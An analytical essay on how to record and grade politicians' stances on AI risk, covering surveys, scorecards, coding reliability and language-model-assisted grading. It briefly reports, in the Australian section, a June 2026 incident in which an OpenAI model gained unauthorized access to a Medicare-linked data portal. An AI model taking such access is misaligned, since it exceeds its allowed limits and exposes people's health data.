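In August 2026, Axios reporters asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president in 2028 whether they supported Bernie Sanders's call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", whether they backed a moratorium on AI data centers, and whether they feared that regulation could make the United States lose the AI race. About half did not respond, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg. Only one person directly answered the question about Sanders's call.

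That question was awkward for a Democrat who wanted to ban uncontrollable systems but let other AI research continue, because any short answer was risky. Taken literally, Sanders's phrase is hard to disagree with, since hardly any politician would defend building uncontrollable machines. But Axios presented it as a call to halt the technology's development, and would presumably have reported a yes in those terms.

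Several of those who replied talked about data centers or energy instead. Senator Mark Kelly's spokesperson said that communities should not have to accept data centers they don't want. The offices of Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker pointed to a bill on data centers' energy costs. Representative Ro Khanna favored a pause on data center construction in three states. On AI itself, he said only that its development should follow the principles of the pope's encyclical on the subject. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff mentioned her data center moratorium bill and declined to comment on halting AI. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticizing Sanders, saying "A pause is fine — but then what?" before turning to energy policy.

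A record that showed only who replied would count Kelly and Khanna as respondents, although neither had taken a position on Sanders's call. It is better to count non-response separately for each question, since the inquiry produced a fair amount of information on data centers but almost none on whether to stop building the most dangerous systems.

The silence was also brief. Associated Press' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (2026) reported that potential Democratic candidates were hurrying to address the risks of AI by September 18. Stokel-Walker's profiles, which include Harris, Newsom and Buttigieg, appeared on December 1 under a subheading about the "clear dividing lines" between the front-runners. Someone who had recorded in August that these three had no position on AI would soon have had to revise the entry.

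Longer interviews give candidates room to explain themselves. In June 2026 the nonprofit Regulating AI started "AI on the Ballot", a series of 20 planned half-hour episodes. *'AI on the Ballot' series aims to spotlight candidates' views* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that both nominees in each featured race receive the same invitation, format and airtime, and that guests know the topics beforehand. The campaigns also get video clips and graphics to use as they like. Advance notice probably makes answers better informed but also more rehearsed.

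Inviting both candidates on equal terms does not guarantee that both will come. The first nine guests announced included Ricketts, Representative Jay Obernolte and the California state senator Scott Wiener, but no two of the nine were running against each other. More guests may have joined later. Until an opponent does, a voter can hear one candidate's views for half an hour but cannot compare them with a similar appearance by the other candidate.

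### The Australian scorecard of 2025

Before Australia's federal election of May 3, 2025, the campaign Australians for AI Safety asked parties and candidates about just two policies. One was an AI Safety Institute, which the campaign defined as a well-funded, independent body that could test frontier models, research risks and advise the government. The other was an AI Act that would impose mandatory guardrails and clear liability on those who develop or use high-risk and general-purpose AI. Good Ancestors, the charity that coordinated the campaign, said it chose requests that Australian politicians could realistically meet. Its website also let voters write to local candidates who had not yet stated a position.

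The choice of policies was sensible because each request was for something a government would visibly do or not do, so anyone could later check the answers against events.

Australians for AI Safety's *The $600 Billion Question* (2025) reported that four weeks before the election, neither the governing Labor Party nor the opposition Coalition of the Liberal and National parties had a position on the scorecard. The final version appeared on April 30. The Greens, the Animal Justice Party, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party of Australia and Trumpet of Patriots fully supported both policies, as did Senator David Pocock and other independents. The Libertarian Party was generally opposed and called the policies "government schemes". Labor and the Coalition each got an orange question mark, according to Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

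The Coalition had replied. It accused Labor of failing to take decisive action and dismissed "holding roundtables, commissioning reports and announcing advisory bodies" as inadequate, but it did not say whether it wanted an institute or an AI Act. Taylor Hawkins, a spokesperson for Foundations for Tomorrow, one of the campaign's allies, called this "policrastination".

Labor won the election. On November 25, 2025, two of its ministers announced an AI Safety Institute that would assess new AI capabilities and advise the government on risks (Ayres and Charlton, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*). Startup Daily's *The Australian government is launching an AI safety institute* (2025) described this as fulfilling a promise Labor had made before the election. The campaigners noted in *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (Australians for AI Safety, 2025)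 that Ed Husic, then Labor's industry minister, had promised an institute in May 2024 at the AI summit in Seoul.

The campaign had grounds for its question mark, because nearly a year had passed since Seoul and every other country that had made the commitment there had kept it. But anyone who read "unclear" as opposition would have been wrong about the institute. The scorecard could have prevented this misreading by showing separately what Labor told the campaign in 2025 and what its minister had promised in 2024.

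Labor's position on the AI Act, recorded as a question mark, was closer to a no, at least for a while. The government's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, kept existing laws as the foundation for dealing with AI's risks (Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*) and rejected a standalone AI Act (*Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks*, 2026). The government changed course in July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced legislation for national AI standards. According to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, the legislation was expected to reach parliament in early 2027.

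On November 10 Albanese went further and promised a regulator for frontier AI companies. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and quickly report incidents, or face significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). This is narrower than the AI Act on the scorecard, which would also have covered businesses that use high-risk AI, but it meets much of the campaign's request. The promise followed an incident in June 2026 in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorized access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) also describes the announcement as coming amid growing unease about such incidents. No answer from Labor in April 2025 could have taken the incident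 into account.

In the Coalition's case, a reader who took the question mark for "unclear" to mean "probably against" would have been about right. In a Senate inquiry in late 2024, two of its senators wrote that they did "not necessarily oppose" an AI Act, but would accept one only as a last resort, to fill gaps that changes to existing laws could not close (McGrath and Reynolds, in *Dissenting report*). A year later the Coalition said it was "pleased to see the Government reject an AI Act" and had been warning for months that such a law would hold back productivity (O’Brien, Hawke and Kennedy (2025), in *TIM AYRES’ EARLY CHRISTMAS PRESENT FOR THE UNIONS*).

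The same orange symbol stood for a promise that Labor later kept, a law that it first rejected and then partly adopted, and a reluctance that later became opposition. In this election, the symbol gave very little information about what either party would do, and a search of the parties' earlier statements would have added some. One election is not enough to show how often "unclear" turns out to mean no.

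A yes also needs careful reading, because a party could create a body with the right name but without the qualities that other supporters cared about. The Greens supported an institute before the election, and Labor created one, but the Greens senator David Shoebridge called Labor's version "another toothless tiger" (Cyber Daily's *Reactions to Labor's National AI Plan mixed*). The campaign's definition of an institute had included independence and good funding.

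### Why candidates stay vague

Political scientists have long studied why candidates avoid clear positions, a practice known as strategic ambiguity. *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (Shepsle 1972) models a vague candidate as a lottery in which voters know only which policies they are likely to get. Whether they vote for such a candidate depends on how they feel about risk.

Suppose AI policies run from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a complete halt). One candidate clearly stands at 5. The other is vague, and voters think this candidate equally likely to be at 2 or at 8. Each voter dislikes policies more the further they are from the voter's own position. If that dislike grows with the square of the distance, the expected dislike of a vague candidate is

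(*m* − *v*)² + *s*²

where *v* is the voter's position, *m* is the average of the candidate's possible positions and *s*² is their variance. The variance is a pure penalty for vagueness, here 9 points. But dislike may instead level off with distance, for example by growing with its square root. A voter who is already unhappy with a policy then hardly minds if it gets a little worse. The table gives the expected dislike in both cases; lower numbers are better for the candidate.

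| Voter's position | Squared distance: clear candidate | Squared distance: vague candidate | Square root: clear candidate | Square root: vague candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 1.73 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 8 | 9 | 18 | 1.73 | 1.22 |

When distances are squared, all three voters prefer the clear candidate. When their square roots are used instead, the voters at 2 and 8 prefer the vague one, because each sees an even chance of getting exactly what they want. If such voters outnumber those in the middle, the vague candidate wins. Shepsle's model predicts that vagueness helps a candidate when enough voters are willing to gamble.

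In *The Politics of Ambiguity*, Alesina and Cukierman (1990) describe a reason for politicians to be vague that does not depend on voters liking a gamble. Politicians in their model care about both policy and winning, and the policy they want differs from the one that would win the most votes. Voters judge an incumbent's preferences from past actions. An incumbent who makes those preferences harder to read can move policy toward their own goals and lose less support at the next election. A senator who wanted to override state AI laws in a state where those laws were popular would have this reason to avoid a questionnaire on preemption.

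In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) tested how voters react to vague candidates. Some hypothetical candidates in their survey experiments took a precise position on a policy scale, and others gave only a range. On average, vagueness did not drive voters away, and it sometimes attracted them. It helped most when voters knew the candidates' parties. Voters assumed that a vague candidate from their own party was close to their view, but they did not assume the worst about a vague candidate from the other party.

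The experiments did not concern AI, an issue on which the parties have no settled positions to guide voters. If the result also holds for AI, a blank entry in a position record may do a candidate very little harm, because supporters will assume the candidate shares their opinions. Waiting to take a position does carry some risk. The pollster Adam Carlson told Axios that the leading Democrats would look slow if Vice President Vance endorsed a data center moratorium before they did.

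AI is a new subject, and some candidates leave questions about it unanswered because they have not made up their minds, or because nobody on a small staff has had time to read about frontier models. The reasoning above does not apply to these candidates, because it assumes that the politician has a view to hide.

### Who answers questionnaires

General questionnaires, which cover many issues besides AI, show how hard it is to get candidates to reply. The nonpartisan group Vote Smart has long sent candidates a policy questionnaire it calls the Political Courage Test. The share who answered fell from about 72% in 1996 to about 48% in 2008. Vote Smart blames party leaders and consultants who advise candidates not to give opponents material for attacks. In 2008 it removed John McCain, then running for president, from its board because he had not completed the test.

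Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, has had lower response rates, but they rose in its survey's early years, from roughly 7% of the candidates it covered in 2018 to roughly 22% in 2020. Vote Smart asks for positions on specific policies, including controversial ones, while Ballotpedia asks mostly open questions, such as what a candidate's main messages are. Candidates can skip the Ballotpedia questions they dislike and treat the survey as free publicity. The groups also cover different mixes of offices, so the figures cannot show that candidates became more or less candid overall.

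The Ballotpedia format has a drawback for a questionnaire on AI risk, since candidates can choose to discuss other subjects, such as schools, instead. Specific questions are more useful to voters, but they give cautious campaigns more reason to stay silent. Front-runners have the least to gain from answering, so most responses may come from candidates who are likely to lose.

Researchers can remove much of the political risk of answering by promising anonymity. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 local officials in 2022 and about 500 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Most supported federal oversight of AI. Democrats favored regulation more strongly, but support among Republicans had grown by the second survey. Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which few candidates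 would admit on a campaign questionnaire.

Politicians may answer anonymous surveys more frankly because no donor or opponent can trace the answers to them. For the same reason, voters cannot use the answers to choose between candidates. The answers could still help someone interpret a public record. If an anonymous survey of state legislators found that most favored a law that only a few would endorse by name, the legislators with no recorded position would probably include many supporters. This comparison would only work if the survey and the public record covered the same question and the same group of politicians, so local officials surveyed in 2023 are a poor substitute for the members of Congress who would vote on rules for frontier AI.

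## Turning statements into categories and grades

Once a compiler has collected votes, letters, interviews and questionnaire replies, a coder has to decide what position they show. The coder first needs a question narrow enough to answer. "Does this candidate support a law requiring independent safety tests of frontier models before release?" works better than "Is this candidate good on AI?", because people disagree about what "good" means. A later vote could also prove the answer to the narrower question wrong.

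The rubric then lists the possible answers and the rule for each. For that question it might look like this:

| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| Supports | Voted for, sponsored or explicitly endorsed a law with this requirement |
| Partly supports | Endorsed mandatory tests, but only after release or only by the developer itself |
| Opposes | Voted against such a law or explicitly rejected the requirement |
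| Unclear | Has discussed frontier AI but not this requirement |
| No evidence | The coder found nothing about frontier AI in the listed sources |

The 35 House members who wrote to the National Cyber Director in May 2026 asked for a voluntary framework. Under this rubric, their signatures would count as unclear, however much concern the letter expresses. The rubric should also include rules for whether a vote outranks a speech and how to handle a politician's change of position.

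Coders should collect the evidence before they grade anyone, using the same sources and date range for every politician. Otherwise they can easily keep searching until they find a quotation that fits their first impression. The coder then assigns a category and notes which rule applied. A second coder does the same without seeing the first coder's choices, and the two rewrite any rule they interpreted differently. When the compiler publishes the category with the quotation, its date and the rule, readers can see exactly where they disagree with the coders.

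### What a single grade can mix together

Many grades combine how much a politician talks about AI, how serious they think the risk is, and what policy they support. A politician can rank high on one of these and low on another. Representative Seth Magaziner recalls that in 2023 Nancy Pelosi, the outgoing Speaker of the House, called AI the most important issue Congress would face. That remark shows how much attention Pelosi thought AI deserved, but not how dangerous she thought it was or which laws she wanted.

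Some scorecards measure activity on purpose. In Kenya, Mzalendo's *MP Scorecard* bases 30% of a member's score on speeches and interventions and 25% on taking part in recorded votes. This is reasonable for checking whether members do their jobs, but a member who gave fifty speeches warning of an AI catastrophe would get the same credit as one who gave as many calling the danger imaginary.

Politicians' beliefs about risk don't determine which policies they support. A politician who thinks a catastrophe is likely might still oppose national rules for fear that they would let China take the lead, while one who dismisses talk of extinction might want strict rules to protect jobs.

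### The NOTUS database

In June 2026 Anusha Mathur, an editor at the American news site NOTUS, published the results of an attempt to sort the members of Congress by their attitude to AI. Mathur collected public statements and proposed bills, and found enough to classify 256 senators and representatives as critical, positive or mixed. (The party totals in the article, 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents, add up to 255.)

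Members usually went into "critical" if they had made skeptical remarks about AI or sponsored a measure for stronger safeguards, such as the GUARDRAILS Act, which seeks to preserve state regulation. Members who wanted deregulation to advance AI usually went into "positive". Mathur's example is Senator Mike Lee, a Republican who had written an article in favor of easier permits for AI infrastructure. "Mixed" was for members truly in the center.

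This rubric counts support for rules as criticism of the technology. Bernie Sanders, who sponsors the bill to halt data center construction, clearly meets its test for "critical", yet he captioned a video "Is AI inherently bad? Of course not." He then asked who controls AI and for what purpose.

Mathur emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with their category. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements, and Mathur adjusted the categories in response. Most of the classifications therefore rest on Mathur's reading alone. In the final version, nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15% were critical, while nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical and fewer than 15% were positive. Mathur concludes that the Republicans are "far more pro-AI" than the Democrats.

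In Newsweek's scorecard of the same Congress, by contrast, the party averages are close together on everything except data centers. The two records may differ partly because they include different members. Newsweek rated every member, and those who had said little may have ended up near the middle, which would pull the averages together. Mathur left out about half of Congress, and the members who had said enough to classify may be more partisan than the rest. NOTUS also used one broad scale, on which views about either data centers or safety rules could move a member toward "critical".

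Mathur's first version had a dozen more Democrats in the critical group. After the emails went out, their communications staff called, wrote and texted to say that "critical" was an oversimplification. One of these Democrats, Dave Min of California, had told a roundtable that if Congress did not think properly about AI's challenges, "I fear that we're going to have a revolution on our hands". In the statement he sent Mathur, he called AI innovation "exciting in so many ways" and also mentioned safety and the effects on workers. Mathur moved him to "mixed".

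These changes may have corrected errors. Mathur had classified Min based on one remark, and Min's later statement does not contradict it, since a person can expect both useful inventions and social upheaval. The rubric made such errors likely because a single safety bill or skeptical comment could be enough to classify a politician as "critical". Asking politicians whether a summary is fair is also ordinary fact-checking.

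But the database may instead have recorded public relations. Min's office sent the new statement after learning about the label, and Mathur mentions no new vote or bill behind the change. Nearly all those who objected wanted to be labeled as more positive about AI. Only one Democrat objected to being called positive, and the only Republican office that asked for a change wanted its member labeled very positive instead of mixed. Mathur thinks some Democrats are uncomfortable looking fully anti-AI. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Mathur that the AI industry's election spending "obviously affects members of Congress".

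The lopsided objections do not settle the question, because a rubric that sets too low a bar for calling people critical would also produce errors in one direction. Knowing what each office sent would help more. An earlier speech that Mathur had missed would be a good reason to correct the entry. A statement written in reply to the email is new evidence, which a record could date and show beside the older remark.

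The changes also affected the overall result. A dozen members are about 9% of the 134 Democrats, so in the first version close to 70% of Democrats were classed as critical, nearly the same as the share of Republicans classed on the opposite side. Democrats looked more hesitant than Republicans only after the Democrats' press offices had replied.

### Checking one coder against another

Mathur describes the method as "inherently subjective" and reports no second coder. A second coder would not have made it objective but would have shown how much depended on one person's judgment. The obvious measure is the share of politicians that both coders put in the same category. However, two people who assigned categories at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, allows for this:

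kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree, and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Suppose two coders sort 100 politicians into Mathur's three categories, with these results:

| | Coder B: critical | Coder B: mixed | Coder B: positive | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: critical | 35 | 14 | 1 | 50 |
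| Coder A: mixed | 4 | 20 | 6 | 30 |
| Coder A: positive | 1 | 6 | 13 | 20 |
| Total for B | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

The coders agree on 35 + 20 + 13 = 68 politicians, so observed agreement is 0.68. Coder A calls half of the politicians critical and coder B calls 40% critical, so by chance both would choose "critical" for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of them. The same calculation gives 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for "mixed" and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for "positive". Chance agreement is therefore 0.36, and

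kappa = (0.68 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.32 / 0.64 = 0.5

The coders achieved half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. The table shows that they chose opposite categories for only two politicians, but coder A called 14 people critical whom coder B called mixed. The dozen Democrats also crossed the boundary between critical and mixed. The coders should rewrite the rule that separates those two categories and test it on politicians they haven't coded yet.

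Kappa can look surprisingly low when one category is rare, as warnings about human extinction are among politicians. Suppose each coder finds such a warning from 5 of 100 politicians, but they agree on only 2 of these. They also agree on the 92 politicians for whom neither found a warning, so they agree on 94% overall. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, however, so kappa is only about 0.37. The low figure is useful here because the coders disagree about 6 of the 8 politicians for whom at least one of them found a warning, and these are the politicians a reader would care about.

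High agreement between coders doesn't guarantee accuracy. Two employees of the same campaign group might share a bias and make the same mistakes, so it helps to choose coders who disagree about AI policy. These checks matter just as much when one of the coders is a language model.

### How TheyWorkForYou summarizes votes

The British charity mySociety has to make many judgments to summarize votes on its website TheyWorkForYou, even though votes seem easier to code than speeches because each is already a yes or a no. It groups votes in the House of Commons into "policies", such as measures to prevent climate change, and marks each vote as for or against the policy.

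Only "scoring votes" count toward an MP's summary, though "informative votes" also appear in the detailed list. A scoring vote should use Parliament's powers, for example to change a law or demand documents. It should also be mostly about the policy in question, overlap little with the scoring votes for other policies, and be noteworthy. A motion that begins "This house believes" is generally informative at most.

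The site then gives the MP a score from 0 to 100 for each policy, with low scores meaning support. An MP who scores from 0 to 5 "consistently voted for" the policy. From 5 to 15 the label is "almost always voted for", from 15 to 40 "generally voted for", and from 40 to 60 "voted a mixture of for and against". Above 60 the same labels apply in reverse order, with "against" replacing "for". If every vote counts equally, an MP who supported a policy in eight of ten scoring votes would score 20 and have "generally voted for" it. Absences don't count, because an MP might be ill, on parental leave, or away by arrangement with an absent opponent.

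According to mySociety's *Everything about TheyWorkForYou’s voting information* (2015), the site used to say that an MP had voted "strongly for" a policy, and readers wrote in to ask how anyone could vote strongly. They thought the word described the MP's feelings, but it referred to consistency across several votes.

TheyWorkForYou also compares each MP with party colleagues. British parties usually tell their MPs how to vote but do not formally publish the instructions, so the site calculates how the party's average MP voted on the same questions and highlights large differences. This usually identifies rebels well. When many MPs rebel together, however, they shift the average, and each looks less rebellious. For some votes, the site now adds reports of party instructions that have become public, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Help & Overview*.

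This kind of comparison can change even if the MP's position does not. In 2025 the site began scoring MPs on the last main Commons vote on an assisted dying bill instead of an earlier one. Labour support was 58% in the later vote, down from 62%, so Labour MPs who voted against the bill no longer counted as breaking significantly with their party (mySociety's *Voting summaries update* (2025)).

Choosing what counts as "for" is sometimes difficult too. In July 2026, mySociety reversed the direction of its policy on income tax thresholds. Freezing a threshold leaves the tax rate unchanged, but people pay more because of inflation. AI policy has a similar problem. NOTUS describes a bipartisan House bill that would set national safety guidelines and prevent states from regulating AI developers. The bill adds regulation compared with having no federal rules, but could reduce it in a state with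 strict laws of its own. A coder has to pick one of these baselines before marking a vote for the bill as support for AI safety rules.

Critics object that TheyWorkForYou scores the wrong votes. An article on the website of Derek Thomas, a former Conservative MP, complains that climate change measures often pass without a recorded vote, and that the site instead uses votes that are really about party politics. The site now includes a few decisions made without a vote, such as the adoption of the 2050 net zero target, and credits them to everyone who was an MP at the time. This recognizes consensus, but it also credits MPs who may have disliked the target and kept quiet.

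The site is cautious about such decisions. For example, it has no published policy on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill because the bill passed all its main stages without recorded votes. This is presumably the bill that Alex Sobel wanted to amend to allow emergency shutdowns of AI systems. Someone who relied on voting summaries could miss the debate.

Another objection is that MPs often vote for things they dislike because their party tells them to. TheyWorkForYou replies that a reluctant vote changes the law as much as an enthusiastic one. That reply works well for a record of what politicians have done, but less well for predicting what an MP would do about AI under a different party leader or in a vote without party instructions.

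The summaries at least depend little on the exact rules. When mySociety tightened its criteria in 2024, 73% of the summaries stayed the same. Only about 120 of roughly 80,000 scores for individual MPs switched between for and against, according to mySociety's *Improving the focus of TheyWorkForYou’s voting summaries* (2024). The makers of an AI scorecard could run the same test by grading everyone under two reasonable rubrics and counting how many grades change. Grades based on only two or three votes would probably change much more often.

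### Why selected votes make politicians look extreme

Advocacy groups usually rate legislators on a small selection of votes. *Artificial Extremism in Interest Group Ratings* (James Snyder, 1992) showed that this can make legislators look more extreme than they are. A group wants to distinguish its supporters from its opponents, so it tends to choose votes that divide the legislature near the middle. Moderates on either side of that division then get nearly the same scores as the extremists on their side.

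Imagine a scale of AI regulation from 0 (no rules) to 100 (the strictest possible rules). Ten bills sit at 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, and each legislator votes for every bill less strict than their own position. A group that scores only the closest votes might use just the bills at 45 and 55.

| Legislator's position | Share of all ten bills supported | Share of the two selected bills supported |
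|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 0% |
| 40 | 40% | 0% |
| 60 | 60% | 100% |
| 70 | 70% | 100% |

The legislators at 40 and 60 are 20 points apart, but the group rates them 100 points apart. Real votes don't divide legislators so neatly, which reduces the exaggeration. A lopsided vote, like the Senate's 99 to 1, instead hides differences by giving nearly everyone the same rating.

Interest groups do not use the same votes every year or in both chambers, so their scales can "shift and stretch", as Groseclose, Levitt and Snyder point out in *Comparing Interest Group Scores across Time and Chambers*. A senator's score might rise from 40 to 60 only because the group picked milder bills that year. Groseclose and colleagues developed a statistical correction for this. Herron (2000), in *Cutpoint-Adjusted Interest Group Ratings*, proposed another way to bring ratings closer to legislators' actual preferences,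 and found in simulations that it improved on the raw scores. Such methods need a good number of votes, and Congress has held very few on AI risk. Until there are more, it is better to list the votes than to turn them into a percentage.

Some groups openly choose issues that help their side. Campaign Lab's *MP Scorecard for 2024 Election* covered votes by British MPs on prominent issues where progressives held the popular position, and scored them with "progressive framing". Someone who knows this can allow for it if they read the rating correctly, and Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz have tested whether people do.

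### JD Vance on one scale and on several

Vice President Vance is hard to place on a single scale because he opposes heavy regulation of AI but also distrusts the largest AI companies. Two articles about his "Trojan horse" remarks to reporters on September 14, 2026 have different titles, *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (IANS, 2026) and *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026). According to IANS, Vance did not explicitly endorse a pause, said that "we want to make sure that we regulate smartly", and wanted Congress and the White House to agree on any rules. A coder who read only the titles could assign him two different positions based on the same remarks.

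NOTUS did not classify Vance, who is not a member of Congress, but his statements show the difficulty of applying its rubric. In Paris in February 2025 he warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. That statement counts as positive. On a podcast in September 2026 he told AI developers, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop" (Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026)), which sounds critical. A coder who weighed both statements would call him mixed, like Dave Min.

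Replacing categories with a numerical grade doesn't help, because a single number can hide a politician's mixed views. On a scale from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), a coder might give Vance 5 for his view of regulation and 2 for his view of AI companies, and average them to 3.5. A voter who wants moderate regulation could easily take 3.5 to mean that Vance wants it too. Another coder might grade only his policies and give him a 5, which would hide his distrust of the companies.

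With separate dimensions, no averaging is necessary:

| Dimension | Vance's position | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| How much he speaks about AI | Often, since at least February 2025 | High |
| How serious he thinks the risks are | Says that there are risks, but not how large | Low |
| Federal regulation | Opposes heavy rules; open to some that Congress and the White House agree on | Moderate |
| A legally required pause | Has not endorsed one | Moderate |
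| Large AI companies | Suspicious of their motives when they ask for rules | High |
| Competition with China | Wants the United States to stay ahead | High |
| Policy on AI and jobs | Unclear | Low |

Risk is the hardest entry to fill in. In Paris, Vance said "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. By September 2026 he was telling reporters that his administration was concerned. He may have become more worried, or he may have been answering a question he could avoid in Paris. On jobs, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) also found it unclear what policies his views would lead to.

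The Frankenstein remark is also easy to misclassify. Vance was asking companies to stop voluntarily, and said in the same interview that they should not come to the government for regulation. He also wanted them to give other businesses tools to defend themselves against AI-assisted hacking. But a coder searching for politicians who want to "stop" dangerous AI might list him with Bernie Sanders, who made a similar call to AI executives. In October Vance compared the push to regulate AI with the response to the COVID-19 pandemic, presumably as an example of overreaction (Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026)). That sounds more hostile to regulation than "regulate smartly" did, so the entry on federal rules needs a date.

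Some people doubt that Vance means what he says about the companies. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, calls it a "half-skeptical act". A coder can't measure sincerity but can check whether a position is new. Vance had already taken this one in his Paris speech. According to the captions of a Dailymotion video of the speech, he said that when a "massive incumbent" requests safety regulations, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

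According to the same passage, Vance opposes strict rules partly because he distrusts large AI companies. A single scale treats his distrust of the companies and his opposition to strict rules as opposites and averages them. Someone who distrusts these companies but wants the government to regulate them strictly would agree with Vance about the companies but not about the law.

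## Using language models to collect and grade statements

Working out where one politician stands on AI can take hours of reading, and the US Congress has 535 voting members. With the help of language models, one person can cover all of them in four steps:

1. A program goes through the list of members, and for each one a language model searches the web for statements about AI.
2. The model copies out the relevant quotations with their dates and links.
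3. The same model or a different one applies a rubric to the quotations and assigns a grade.
4. A person checks some of the output.

A mistake at one step carries over to the next. If the search misses a speech, the grade won't reflect it, however well the model applies the rubric.

### Three records of Congress

*What Washington Says About AGI* (Roe, 2026), published in January, is an early study of this kind. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched for public statements by every member of Congress. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how far competition with China drove their views. Repeating the searches and scoring would cost about $300, or less than 60 cents per member.

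Claude found no substantial quotations about AI for 151 members. That leaves roughly 380 with substantial quotations, while NOTUS had enough material to classify 256 by hand. Roe listed 21 members who took AGI seriously, but the list describes seven of them as mainly or only concerned with winning an AI race, so it is not a count of members worried about catastrophe. Taking AGI seriously did not depend on party, but most of the members with the greatest concern about existential risk were Democrats.

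Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each score it might give. Roe averaged the possible scores, weighted by these probabilities, because the average is steadier than a single answer. If GPT-4o gave a 60% probability to a score of 90 and 40% to a score of 30, the member would get 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66. A reader who sees only the 66 cannot tell that the possible scores were 90 and 30. Roe called the scores noisy, though reasonable in spot checks, and agreed with a commenter that a separate verification pass would have been good.

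In November, Oz Amram launched the AI Risk Record, a site that grades members of Congress and tracks their positions on four safety topics. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) counts 42 senators and 120 House members of the next Congress whose statements take catastrophic risk seriously, which earns them an A or a B. Claude did all the initial collecting and grading. Amram then checked nearly every senator's grade and changed a few, but checked the House less thoroughly, so the Senate count is more reliable.

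Even the Senate check can miss errors. A reviewer who sees an A next to a strong quotation is likely to agree with the grade, but a second coder working independently might have chosen a B. Reviewing grades also doesn't reveal statements that Claude never found.

A similar project, DConAI, covers a wider range of topics and charts support over time. Amram thinks it has had less human review and has proposed merging the two projects. Comparing their records before any merger could help catch errors, since any member whose grades differ is worth a closer look.

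### Why the counts do not show a trend

Someone who put the two counts side by side might conclude that concern in Congress had grown about eightfold in ten months. But the studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Roe | Amram |
|---|---|---|
| Published | January 2026 | November 2026 |
| Members covered | The Congress then in office | The next Congress, after the midterms |
| What counts | Taking AGI seriously | Taking catastrophic risk seriously |
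| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search, GPT-4o to score | Claude for the first pass |
| Human check | Spot checks | Nearly all senators, fewer House members |
| Result | About 20 | 162 |

A senator who warns about AI-designed viruses but never mentions AGI could easily get a B from Amram and be left off Roe's list. A more thorough search would also find more worried members, even if nobody had said anything new.

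Some of the increase is probably real. In September, LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that lawmakers of both parties were floating proposals amid growing concern that developers could lose control of frontier models. To measure the change, someone would have to use the same model and rubric to grade old and new statements, and include only members who have served in both Congresses. Roe published the extracted quotations, so anyone could start by regrading those under Amram's rubric. They would still have to account for differences in the sources the two searches covered.

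### A score and a confidence figure for every senator

The website OpenPolicy AI, founded by Juhyun Nam and Grady McCarter, uses Claude to classify each vote, bill or statement and a fixed formula to turn the classifications into a score. A floor vote has a weight of 1.0, sponsoring a bill 0.9, a press release 0.4 and a social media post 0.2, and older evidence counts for less. The formula always gives the same result for the same classifications, which makes the scores easy to reproduce. However, any mistake in the classifications or dates carries over into the scores.

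OpenPolicy AI's scores measure agreement with five AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. One principle concerns robustness, security and safety, and its indicators in *Our Scoring Formula* include testing and incident reporting. None of the indicators mentions extinction or loss of control, so a senator could score 100% without having considered either.

The scores in OpenPolicy AI's *All Politicians*, the site's May 2026 list of senators, barely distinguish one senator from another. Thirty-four senators scored exactly 80%, including Bernie Sanders and the Alabama Republican Tommy Tuberville. Eight scored 30% with 26% confidence, including Ted Cruz, who championed the ban on state AI laws, and Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat. The site probably had very little evidence specific to each senator, since so many of the figures are identical.

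The individual pages contain plainer errors. Senator Jon Ossoff's score of 81% is said to rest on 16 evidence items, but OpenPolicy AI's *Jon Ossoff* lists only five, because the site counted each item once for every principle it touched. The site dates the Senate's 2025 vote to strike the ban on state AI laws to July 1, 2001. If the formula uses that date, it treats an important recent vote as about 25 years old. The site also dates a press release about a June 2023 hearing to February 2026, which makes it look too recent.

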